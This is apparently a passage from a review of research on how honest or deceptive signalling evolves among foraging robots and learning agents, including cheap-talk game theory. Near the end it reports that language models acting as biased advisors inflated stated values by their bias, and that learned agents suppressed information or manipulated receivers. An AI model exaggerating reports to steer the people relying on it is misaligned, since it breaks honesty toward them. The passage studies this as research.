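| Strangers | Group | Lowest | +7.1% | The same, but with weak poison signals |
| Strangers | Individual | Middle | −4.7% | Away from the food |

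Either relatedness or group selection alone was enough to produce useful signals. Colonies did worse with lamps than without them only when both were missing.

The effect of group selection depended on relatedness. Among strangers, switching from individual to group selection turned a loss from signalling into a gain. Among clones, the switch did not increase the gain from signalling, presumably because clones already had no conflict. The percentages are an imperfect guide to signal quality because each treatment has its own baseline.

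### The price of group selection

Rewarding whole teams can hurt performance even without communication. With the lamps disabled, unrelated robots under group selection foraged worse than robots in any other treatment. They couldn't signal, so the difference came from how well selection improved their driving. Robots were selected by their colony's performance, so poor foragers in good colonies became parents instead of good foragers in poor colonies.

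The same rule produced the best foragers of all when the robots were clones. The average score of ten robots with the same genome is a better measure of that genome than one robot's score, which can be high by luck.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues report in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* that unrelated robots under group selection signalled reliably with light but scored about the same as unrelated robots under individual selection, which had no useful signals. Group selection had made the signals cooperative but the foraging worse, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

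They suggest a different cause for the low scores, the mixing of teams between generations. Parents from the best teams mated with robots from other teams, and the experimenters regrouped the offspring at random, which broke up combinations that had worked well together. The regrouping was necessary because teams that bred only among themselves would soon have become clones. Losing those combinations may well have held back the colonies with lamps, where robots needed compatible habits of signalling and responding. It is a less convincing explanation for the colonies without lamps, where robots had little to coordinate.

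A simpler simulation, in which 20 artificial ants searched for food, showed the same drawback. A small item was worth 1 point to the ant that carried it home. A large item needed two carriers and was worth 16 points, which all 20 ants shared equally, so each got 0.8. An ant that worked on large items therefore gave up 0.2 points to benefit its team. Among strangers under individual selection, fewer than 10% of the ants evolved to do this. Under team selection, most were altruists, but average scores were no better. Clones scored higher than strangers under either kind of selection.

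The ants could call for help with a large item, but the researchers had built in the call, and no ant could make it falsely. The simulation therefore tests the drawbacks of team selection but not honesty. Floreano and colleagues conclude from both tasks that engineers should use clones together with team selection. Engineers then also do not need to measure each robot's contribution, which is often impossible when robots do a job jointly.

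### Food signals, poison signals and lock-in

Clones under group selection had no incentive to deceive each other, but they didn't all evolve the same code. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those eight they moved away from blue light. Both codes are honest because the light signals to other robots what the sender has found. The arena has only two red objects, so a warning about the poison also identifies the food.

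Floreano and colleagues measured signalling by subtracting the share of time that robots were lit at the poison from the share at the food. They measured response by placing each robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its lamp on and testing whether it was attracted. Across the 20 runs the two measures had a correlation of 0.74, so signals and responses had evolved to fit each other.

Colonies that signalled food scored 259.6 on average, against 197.0 for colonies that signalled poison. A robot can keep its blue light on for as long as it feeds, but it loses a point for every step it stays at the poison to warn others. The blue light also helps robots find the food when a crowd of feeding robots blocks the food's red glow.

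Populations that had settled on the poison signal nevertheless kept it. Over the last 200 generations, none of the 20 populations changed codes. To reach the better code, a colony that marks poison and avoids blue light needs two changes at once, and either change alone lowers its score. If a mutation makes its robots light up at the food, they drive their companions away from it. If a mutation makes them approach blue light, they go to the poison.

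In the Lewis game, the two working codes are equally good, so it hardly matters which one a population adopts. Among the robots, eight populations settled on the poison signal through an early accident and scored about a quarter less than they might have.

Populations could change their code more easily when their robots signalled less often. Under group selection, clones with the poison code had their lamps on for 82.3% of the time they were detecting poison, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for strangers under group selection. In the last 200 generations, three populations of individually selected clones and one of group-selected strangers switched from the poison to the food signal. Four cases are not many, but they fit the explanation, since robots that rarely signal lose less while the code changes.

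In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations* (2012), Wischmann, Floreano and Keller looked for the point at which populations diverge. They evolved 20 populations of robots in groups of 20 clones. The robots had lamps in two colours and could detect food only when they were on top of it. Every population came to mark food with one of the colours. In nine populations, robots also showed the other colour elsewhere in the arena, which in effect signalled the absence of food. These nine scored 0.168 on average, while the 11 populations with a single signal scored 0.196.

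The split appeared within the first ten generations and lasted for all 1,000. To find its cause, Wischmann and colleagues tested the robots of each generation with one colour blocked in one part of the arena. In the populations with two signals, blocking the extra colour away from the food lowered the score in every generation after the first. By then the robots depended on the signal, so a mutation that dropped it would have hurt them.

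In the last test, ten robots from one population shared an arena with ten from another. Populations with one signal lost 43.6% of their score, while those with two lost 16.1%. The two-signal populations, which had scored lower among their own members, now scored higher (0.14 against 0.111). No population had evolved with outsiders present, so a team's score among its own members may be a poor guide to how well its signals work around outsiders.

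A more recent experiment shows that a population can remain far from the best available code even when sender and receiver share the same score. Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, evolved 40 populations of paired agents on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites. Only the sender could detect which site had food, and both agents were scored only on the receiver's time at the food. The sender could transmit a signal of any strength, but only while both were in the nest. Without communication, a pair could score at most 0.2.

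None of the populations evolved the obvious code, a different signal strength for each site. A sender that had found food close to the nest got back sooner, so when its signal first reached the receiver accidentally revealed the food's location. Receivers began to use this cue almost as soon as it appeared, and the pairs developed a code based on it that scored 0.472.

Bernard and colleagues then made the senders move at a fixed speed, so that their timing no longer carried information. The new populations learned to use signal strength and reached 0.510, but they took 42 times as many generations to exceed 0.2. None of the original populations, which could use either code, switched to the better one in 25,000 generations. The common score gave senders no reason to withhold information or mislead receivers, but it did not lead the pair to the most useful way of communicating.

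### How strangers hide food

In the 2007 study, unrelated robots under individual selection lit up mostly away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they were attracted to blue light. It isn't obvious why selection would favour approaching a light that tends to be away from the food.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), began with robots that couldn't control their lamps. At each step, a robot's lamp came on with a probability of one half, wherever the robot was. From the third generation on, there was significantly more blue light near the food than elsewhere because the robots had learned to gather there, so the light revealed where the food was. After generation 9, robots were reliably attracted to blue light.

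To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues used entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them at every step from the most blue light to the least. Then they counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If $p_q$ is the share of steps in which the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$, the uncertainty $H$ and the information index $I$ are

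$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q \qquad\qquad I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H_{\max} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter. The index is 0 if the light gives no clue to the food's direction and 1 if it always gives the direction away. If the food lies in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, $H$ is 0.94 and the index is 0.32.

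In the main experiment, the robots' use of their lamps evolved along with the rest of their behavior, in groups of unrelated robots under individual selection. At first the robots lit up at random. As they got better at finding food, they crowded around it, and their light gave more information about where it was. The index of this information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A value of 0.12 means, for example, that the food is in the brightest quarter about half of the time, twice as often as by chance.

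Robots that stayed dark at the food then did better, because fewer rivals came to push them away. Information fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison or anywhere else.

The information that blue light gave about the food's location never reached zero, and the robots stayed slightly attracted to the light until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between senders and listeners. While blue light is a good guide to food, many robots follow it, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts many rivals and loses much fitness. Once most robots have stopped lighting up there, the light is a poor guide and listeners respond to it less. A robot that still lights up at the food then loses little, so selection hardly removes the mutations that switch its lamp on. The system settles where mutation adds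 information about as fast as the weakened selection removes it.

The timing fits this account. Attraction to blue light rose until generation 36 and then declined until about generation 200. From generation 36 on, attraction averaged 0.06, compared with 0.2 for robots with random lamps. Direct evidence for the feedback is weaker. If the account is right, selection against lighting up at the food should be stronger when robots are more attracted to blue. The average correlation between the two was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

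Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate by a factor of 100 from generation 250 on. Robots then lit up at the food a third less often, as the account predicts, but the lamps carried as much information as before. With fewer harmful mutations the robots foraged better, so more of them gathered at the food, and the larger crowd made up for each robot lighting up less often. A robot that switches off its own lamp can't stop the few lamps still lit around it from revealing the food.

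Weak selection also allowed the robots' behavior to vary widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

### Deception or silence?

The 2007 paper called the strangers' behaviour deceptive, and so did National Geographic's headline about the 2009 experiment, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri's thesis reinterprets the behaviour as concealment. That fits the robots keeping their lamps dark at the food, but the lamps they lit elsewhere could still have drawn other robots away.

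Strangers scored 4.7% less than robots without lamps. Silence doesn't fully explain this, because strangers that merely kept quiet should have scored about the same as robots without lamps, or slightly better, as some information still leaked out. Mitri traces the loss to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light. On a scale where 1 means a whole trial spent at the food, these robots averaged 0.01, while robots with the best level of attraction averaged 0.29. But even with scores near zero, 2.3% of robots would lower the average by only about 2%, which is less than half of the gap.

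The lamps away from the food may therefore have misled some robots, although harmful mutations in how robots respond to blue light could have the same effect, since these matter only when there is blue light to see. Blocking the lamps only away from the food, as Wischmann and colleagues did with their clones, would help to distinguish these explanations. If robots then found the food more often and those already feeding lost points, this would show that the stray lights were deceptive. So far, there is strong evidence for suppression but only circumstantial evidence for active deception.

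### From strangers to clones by degrees

Most relatives share more genes than strangers do but fewer than clones. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each level. Each group had eight robots, and only six could fit at the food. Selection was always individual, so any difference between the treatments came from relatedness.

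Mitri and colleagues defined relatedness as the probability that a listener is the signaller's clone, and set it by mixing clones in different proportions. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, 42 of the 56 possible pairings of signaller and listener are between clones, which gives a relatedness of 0.75. Groups of six clones and two different outsiders gave 0.54, and groups made up of sets of three, three and two clones gave 0.25. The robots can't recognise one another or aim a signal at particular listeners, so the researchers argue that only the average relatedness should matter, even though the outsider in a group of seven clones has no relatives there.

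Their reliability index is the information index calculated without the steps at which a robot sees no blue light. It therefore measures how informative the light is when a robot sees it, and the absence of light alone does not lower it.

Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and performance rose with reliability (correlation 0.84). More closely related robots lit up more at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere. Performance improved up to a relatedness of 0.75 but did not differ detectably between 0.75 and 1, so a group could include an outsider without measurable harm to performance.

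A correlation of 0.58 means that relatedness accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability. Populations with the same relatedness still ended up with rather different signals, as would be expected if codes depend on chance events early on and then become hard to change.

To test whether relatedness raised scores by some means other than the lamps, Mitri and colleagues evolved populations that couldn't see blue light. Relatedness had no significant effect on performance in these populations, which is good evidence that its benefit came through the signals.

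At a relatedness of 0, robots that could see the lamps scored significantly lower than blind ones. This bears on the question of deception because it again suggests that watching the lamps did strangers some harm. Mitri and colleagues point out that blind robots gave away the food's location by accident, because nothing selected against it, while sighted strangers evolved to hide it. This explains why the blind robots' lamps were more reliable, but not why the blind robots scored higher, since they couldn't see the lamps.

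The index is more limited than its name suggests, because it measures only how well the light predicts the food's direction, whichever direction that is. If the food lay in the darkest quarter 70% of the time, the index would be 0.32, the same as if it lay in the brightest quarter that often. This suits comparisons of food signals with poison signals, since both are useful to listeners that know how to respond. But a population whose lamps consistently drew listeners away from food could also get a high score, so judging whether a signal is honest also requires the performance figures.

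The amount of signalling would have been a badly misleading measure of the robots' honesty, though biologists often use it when they can't tell what an animal perceives. The total time that lamps were on had no significant correlation with relatedness. Populations that signalled more did worse among strangers (a correlation of −0.49) and better among clones (0.88), with no significant relationship at the three levels of relatedness in between. Populations with more reliable signals did better at every relatedness above 0.

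A robot whose lamp is on half of the time may be marking the food, marking the poison or flashing at random, so the amount of signalling alone does not show whether it is honest. The same is true of animals. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Biologists count both as honest, because a begging chick gets food that its nest-mates would otherwise have had, whereas an alarm call mostly benefits others.

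When Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for each step a robot had its lamp on, signalling frequency became a somewhat better guide to relatedness and foraging performance. It now rose with relatedness (0.48) and was associated with better foraging at a relatedness of 0.54 and above, though still with worse foraging at 0 and 0.25. The links between relatedness, reliability and performance stayed much the same, so they don't depend on robots being able to signal without losing points.

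### Small networks and a mild conflict

The controllers have no hidden layer, and their only memory is a trace of food or poison that fades within a few seconds. A robot can't recognise a companion that misled it, remember the occasion or learn during its life to ignore blue light. Listeners become more sceptical only over generations. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, 2020) describes evolved signals of this kind as a small set that triggers hard-wired reactions and doesn't change after deployment. The strangers' failure to cooperate therefore shows the effect of individual selection on robots that can't hold each other to account. Agents with memories and reputations might do better under the same scoring.

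Crowding is the only source of conflict, and it is mild. Under individual selection, a robot competes with 999 others to become a parent, and only nine of them are in its colony. Starving those nine would hardly improve its chances, so it benefits from their absence mainly because it has more room at the food. The experiments had room at the food for eight of ten robots, or six of eight. Strangers might have had little reason to hide the food if there had been room for everyone, and much more if there had been room for only two. Mitri's thesis suggests trying several patches of food, where robots might do best to head for a moderate crowd, since it would indicate food with room left.

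The robots also had only one kind of fact to communicate, and nearly all of the evolution took place in simulation. The researchers did transfer evolved genomes from the 2007 experiment to real robots, which behaved the same way.

Free riding can also undermine communication, as it did among simulated agents in a different task, whereas the robots' problem was concealment. In *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (2016), foraging agents evolved to cluster using signals that used energy. The researchers then silenced five agents without changing how they responded to signals. These agents saved energy while still using the others' signals, and slowly took over the population. The clusters disappeared along with the signallers, although no agent had sent a false signal. Signalling carried no penalty in Floreano's arena, so communication could be lost this way only in the version where Mitri and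 colleagues penalised producing light.

The robot experiments also varied kinship in much finer steps than group credit. Mitri and colleagues tested five degrees of relatedness, but only under individual selection. Floreano and colleagues compared pure individual selection with pure group selection. Neither experiment tried a mixture, in which a robot's chance of becoming a parent would depend partly on its own score and partly on its colony's.

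## How much common interest learned communication needs

Many agents have partly shared interests because they gain from some of each other's successes and lose from others. In 1982, economists worked out how much honest communication two such agents can sustain if both reason perfectly. Since 2018, researchers who train agents by trial and error have disagreed about whether agents can learn to communicate that honestly, or whether they must share the whole reward before their messages mean anything.

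### A sender with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects how well both of them do. The sender can say anything, and the message itself doesn't change either one's payoff. For example, a scout might see how much food there is and report to foragers, who then decide how many of them should go. The scout always wants slightly more foragers to go than the foragers themselves would choose.

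In the standard example, the state $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its action $y$ to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias $b$, which both of them know. Their losses are

$$L_R = (y-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad L_S = (y-\theta-b)^2$$

Exact reports can't last when $b = 0.1$. If the receiver believes them, a sender that sees 0.5 reports 0.6, because it does best when the action is 0.6. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender does better by reporting 0.7.

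Vague reports can be honest even when the sender wants a slightly higher action than the receiver does. Suppose the state is between 0 and 1, and the sender wants an action 0.1 above it. The sender says "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees 0.25 wants an action of 0.35. Saying "low" gets within 0.2 of that, while saying "high" overshoots by 0.3, so the sender reports truthfully. At exactly 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent. Below 0.3, the sender would still like to exaggerate slightly, but its only alternative is to say "high", which raises the action too much.

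The "high" interval is longer because the sender is biased upwards. For a sender on the boundary to be indifferent, each interval has to be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $N$ intervals these extra lengths add up to $2bN(N-1)$, and they have to fit between 0 and 1. A code with $N$ intervals is therefore possible only if

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. From 0.25 upwards only one is left, which means that the sender's messages carry no information. (Kono and Kandori found some incorrect statements in the original proof that such codes exist. As Kono and Kandori (2021) also showed, the theorem itself is correct.)

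With $b = 0.1$, the two-interval code cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's by the same amount, from 0.093 to 0.041. Both would do better if the sender always reported the exact state, since the receiver would then lose nothing and the sender only 0.01. The sender would commit to this in advance if it could, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

A bigger vocabulary doesn't help either. Garrido-Merchán calls the bound a hard limit that no architecture can exceed, and concludes that when agents' interests partly conflict, a coarse code may be the correct result of training rather than a failure.

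### What a sharing weight buys

The bias measures how far apart two agents' goals are, and sharing rewards brings the goals closer together. Suppose the sender's own score is highest when the action is $B$ above the state, and each agent also counts the other's score with a sharing weight $w$. The sender then does best at $\theta + B/(1+w)$ and the receiver at $\theta + wB/(1+w)$. Only the gap between these matters, so the remaining bias is

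$$b = B\,\frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

For a pair whose goals are 0.3 apart, too far for any honest talk under individual reward, this gives:

| Sharing weight | Remaining bias | Most intervals in a stable code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 (no information) |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.043 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

A sharing weight just above 0.09 is enough to make two honest signals possible, but most of the gain in precision comes only as the weight approaches 1. The weight an engineer needs therefore depends on whether agents should signal that there is a lot of food or report the amount to two decimal places.

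These are the best codes that perfect reasoners could sustain. Learners may do worse, because babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero.

### The negotiation game of 2018

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* studied this question with neural networks. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random between four and ten, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the second had to accept.

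The agents had up to two channels. On the proposal channel, each saw the other's proposed division, which was binding if accepted. The symbol channel carried cheap talk in strings of arbitrary symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or refuse without seeing them.

The researchers trained selfish pairs, each agent on its own reward, and prosocial pairs on the sum. They scored each pair by its joint reward as a fraction of the most it could have earned, averaged over 20 training runs:

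| Reward | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own (sharing weight 0) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Sum (sharing weight 1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents negotiated quite well when they could see each other's proposals. They started with greedy offers, then made concessions and ended up with roughly equal shares. When they could exchange only symbols, they did no better than with no communication. One agent or the other took everything, and most messages were a single symbol repeated. A classifier predicted the agents' private values from their messages with 21% accuracy for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% by chance.

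In prosocial pairs, the same test gave 26% for the first agent and 81% for the second. Although the rules assigned no roles, the second agent had become the speaker and announced what it valued, and the first used this information to propose a good division.

The researchers took this as evidence that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". They also cited Sobel and Crawford for the view that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests diverge by a finite amount. Sobel and Crawford's model, however, allows coarse communication until the divergence becomes substantial. The researchers noted that their own agents had no memory of earlier games, and that repeated play might make lying punishable.

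Prosocial agents scored 0.95 without communicating, and communication added only 0.04. Sharing the reward raised the score by 0.18 even with no channel. Communication had little to add because agents can do well with a simple rule and no messages. If one agent always takes everything, the pair earns about 73% of the maximum on average, close to what the selfish pairs got. If the first agent instead keeps the items it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, the pair earns about 93% without either agent communicating its values. Communication closed most of the remaining gap and made results more consistent, with the standard deviation across games falling from 0.11 to 0.02. But because silent agents already score so high, the task is a weak test of whether agents need language.

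Another experiment trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. A selfish agent with only the symbol channel collected between 97% and 100% of everything it valued from prosocial partners. Those partners were easy to exploit because the reward was shared on only one side. Prosocial agents in these mixed communities developed a language in only one setting, where half the community was prosocial and agents could not identify their partners. When agents could recognise their partners, they seem to have relied on recognition and ignored the messages.

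### Targets on a circle

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, objected that two reward schemes are too few to show the effect of conflict. They built a game in which an angle, $b$, sets the amount of conflict. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 256. The receiver then picks a point. The receiver's target, which it can't see, lies $b$ degrees further round the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target, and each learns only from its own loss.

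Without communication, both agents are off by 90° on average. At $b = 0$ they want the same point. At $b = 180°$ their losses always add up to 180°, so every degree one agent gains is a degree the other loses. The researchers tested seven levels of conflict, 30° apart. For each level, they tried 100 training configurations, ran each one five times and reported the best.

Separately rewarded agents learned to communicate. Their combined loss was well below 180° when their targets were close and rose steadily as the targets moved apart. Communication became erratic and negligible when the targets were about 120° apart, and it stopped when they were 180° apart.

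The steady rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined loss would rise with $b$ even if the messages stayed equally informative. The receiver can't be at both targets at once, so even a perfect code leaves a combined loss of $b$. The breakdown at 120° is stronger evidence, since the agents could have reduced their combined loss to 120° but barely got it below 180°.

Noukhovitch and colleagues present the breakdown as confirming Sobel and Crawford's result that communication fails beyond a certain bias, but the games are less alike than this suggests, because the 1982 model uses a line and theirs uses a circle. On a line, the intervals of a stable code get longer in the direction of the sender's bias. On a circle, they would have to get longer all the way round and still join up with the first one, which is impossible. By this reasoning, no fixed interval code is stable on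 the circle at any conflict between 0° and 180°. The agents' behaviour is consistent with this, since they generally kept adjusting their policies without settling on one, while their losses stayed low. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to exchange useful information under partial conflict, but not that they reach the equilibria of the 1982 model.

### Communication and manipulation

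When Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol, combined losses fell further, especially where conflict was high, which counts as better communication by the usual measures. But when the targets were 120° or 150° apart, the receiver landed almost exactly on its own target, and the sender's loss was close to the full 120° or 150°, more than the 90° it would have lost by sending nothing.

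Following the biological literature, the researchers call an exchange communication only if both sides gain from it. If either the sender or the receiver gains at the other's expense, they call it manipulation. Here the receiver inferred the target from messages that the sender would have done better to scramble. The signal harmed its sender without deceiving anyone, much like the lamps of robots that revealed the location of food by shining in a crowd.

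The sum of two agents' losses doesn't show how evenly the losses are split. When the agents' targets are 120° apart, losses of 0° and 120° have the same total as losses of 60° each. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest summing the squared losses instead, which gives 14,400 for the uneven split and 7,200 for the even one. They recommend this measure only for choosing between training configurations, and they also advise comparing each agent's loss with its loss without communication.

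The manipulation arose because the sender's network, which produced a mean and a variance for its number, learned badly. When the researchers had the network produce the logarithm of the variance instead, losses became much more even, and results at 120° and 150° improved overall. The conflict of interest made it possible for one agent to exploit the other, but this detail of the sender's output largely determined whether it happened. The breakdown near 120° is therefore probably specific to the symbol-sending networks rather than a general limit.

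### The negotiation game again

The same team then rebuilt the 2018 negotiation game with selfish agents. When proposals were visible, their results were similar to the original's. With no channel, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, whereas in the original the second agent did. The results differed more with the symbol channel, which had changed the original game from one-sided domination to erratic alternation. In the new version the channel changed nothing, and the first agent still dominated. The original code was not public, and several weeks of work with the original researchers didn't resolve the difference.

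To test whether inventing a language was too hard for the agents, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the free symbols with a much easier choice. For each of the three kinds of item, an agent could show its partner that part of its proposal or hide it. To communicate, an agent only had to learn to show all three parts.

The second agent learned to show its proposals, while the first learned to hide everything, and their rewards stayed the same as when they couldn't communicate. The first agent benefited from hiding its proposals because the second then accepted whatever it was given. When the proposals were visible, the two agents split the rewards more evenly. In the robot studies, this behavior is called information suppression. The 2018 paper described agents that couldn't make use of cheap talk, but the new evidence suggests that one of them could have communicated easily and was better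 off not doing so.

To test whether the first agent's advantage was preventing communication, the researchers changed how the game ends. Originally, an agent could accept a proposal it hadn't seen. In the new version, the game ended only when an agent matched the proposal its partner had just made. Agents could no longer be exploited by accepting blindly, and without a channel both did equally badly. With the symbol channel, both earned clearly more than without it, although rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low.

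This refutes the claim that selfish agents can't learn to use free symbols in negotiation, although they still didn't use them in the original game. Besides removing an advantage, the new rule gives both agents a new reason to talk. They have to name the same division without seeing each other's proposals, which is a coordination problem much like the Lewis game.

### Learners in the biased-sender game

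The equilibria of the circle and the negotiation game have not been worked out, so the agents can't be compared with them. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) returns to the biased-sender game, where the best possible code is known. The sender and receiver each used a simple form of Q-learning and experimented less over time. With just six possible states, babbling becomes the only equilibrium at a bias of about 0.3.

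Almost all of the simulations, 1,000 at each of 101 levels of bias, ended at or very near an equilibrium. Messages became less informative as the bias grew. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on either the most informative code available or the second most informative. Below 0.1, where many codes were possible, they often settled on less informative ones, and they reported the state perfectly only when the bias was almost zero. Increasing the number of messages from six to nine made no real difference, as the theory implies.

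When low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver had several equally good actions and that its choice among them benefited the sender. Whatever the cause, the sender manipulated the receiver, in a game where the messages would not have made a perfectly rational receiver worse off.

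Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different result with a receiver that doesn't learn. It always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it as well as possible, while the sender never quite stops experimenting. With no bias and 21 states, the sender learned codes worth at least 98% of the value of full information, even when it started by babbling. It didn't learn to report every state exactly, because its occasional random messages lead the receiver to hedge towards the middle, and the sender then gains by exaggerating to compensate.

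Calvano and colleagues proved that a biased sender can't settle on any equilibrium, and in simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2 its code kept cycling. The sender used the same message for all high states. In each lower state, it learned to use the message for a higher state, the receiver came to read that message as a lower state, and the sender moved up again. The lowest message fell out of use and lost its meaning, which made it attractive to the sender in middle states. Throughout this cycle, the receiver learned more from the messages than it would have from the best fixed code, and both agents did better than in the best equilibrium.

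That conflicts with Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative protocol that isn't an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". In the simulations, no single protocol lasted, but the agents' communication stayed informative. The hard limit on precision applies to codes that have stopped changing.

The rotating code is informative but not very honest. The sender keeps inflating its reports, and they remain useful only because the receiver immediately reinterprets them. Calvano and colleagues expect that a slower receiver might get less information, and that communication could even collapse into babbling. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver was slower and still got a good deal of information, but the sender eventually stopped experimenting, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

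A third test used senders that had learned to communicate long before the game began. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked each for a single message to the receiver. They measured how much of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and left one model out of the averages because it often broke the required format:

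| Bias | Intervals in the best stable code | Information in that code | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true number plus their bias. With a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, a model would report 0.62. A receiver that has this information can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. But a receiver that takes the report at face value is deceived and takes the action that is best for the sender.

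Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the best code has, models trained to reason step by step named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. So some models can work out the strategic answer but don't look for it unprompted. The test didn't reward models for their messages, so it measures how they already behave when interests conflict. It provides little evidence about what they would learn if training rewarded them for the receiver's actions.

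### Necessary and sufficient

Agents can learn to communicate without a shared reward. Those with a sharing weight of 0 learned useful codes on the circle, in the altered negotiation game and in the biased-sender game. They do need some overlap in the outcomes they want, but the rules of a game can create that overlap even when the agents' rewards aren't combined.

It is less clear whether communication needs any overlap in interests at all. *Communication and Common Interest* generated random games, each with three states and three actions. It measured common interest by how similarly the two players ranked the actions in each state, from 0 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and examined 1,500 games at each level. The share of games with an equilibrium in which the receiver used informative signals rose steadily with common interest, but a few games had such an equilibrium even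 when common interest was zero.

A constructed game shows how that can happen. In one state, the players rank the three actions in opposite orders, but both get 5 from the middle one and 6 from their favourite. The receiver would gain by switching to its own favourite in this state, but it doesn't switch because the sender sometimes sends the same signal in another state, where that action would give the receiver nothing. The ambiguity therefore keeps the receiver on the middle action, which gives both players nearly as much as their favourites would. The signals in this game carry 0.67 of a possible 1.58 bits of information about the state.

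Two players can therefore have opposite rankings without being in total conflict. The paper does not claim to have found informative equilibria in games where one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Using a later model of evolving signallers, *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) found that common interest strongly predicts how much information passes between the players, again with rare exceptions where information passes even though common interest is almost absent. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a proof by Elliott Wagner that signallers whose strategies never stabilise can pass on some information even when their interests are wholly opposed.

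Part of the disagreement is about what counts as communication. If it has to benefit both sides, then some common interest is necessary by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Common interest isn't strictly necessary if any transfer of information counts, because a receiver can sometimes get information from a sender against the sender's interest.

Overlapping interests don't guarantee informative communication. In the original negotiation game, the agents usually valued the items differently, so a good trade could have left both better off than an even split of everything. The first agent still hid its proposals because it already got nearly everything without communicating. Even agents with identical interests can send messages that carry no information, and they may have nothing useful to tell each other. In about one in nine of the random games with identical rankings,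 the same action was best in every state, so knowing the state wouldn't have changed the best choice.

The first agent's position also shows how much sharing a particular game might need. When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, each got roughly 60% of the most it could have earned. Suppose the first agent gets 100% in silence and the second gets nothing. With a sharing weight of $w$, the first agent's reward is 1 in silence and $0.6 + 0.6w$ with open proposals, so it gains from open proposals only if $w$ exceeds about two thirds. On the circle, with targets 30° apart, a weight of zero was enough. Neither team trained negotiators at any weight between 0 and 1, so this estimate is untested.

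## Keeping individually rewarded agents honest by other means

Engineers can't always make agents share a reward. For example, two delivery robots may belong to rival firms, neither of which wants its robot serving the other's customers. Signals that harm the sender only when it lies could keep such agents honest, as they can among unrelated animals. Researchers who train agents have mostly tried other methods: letting listeners keep learning, punishing lies, giving agents reputations, constraining the sender's training, or rewarding agents for influencing one another.

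### Listeners that keep learning

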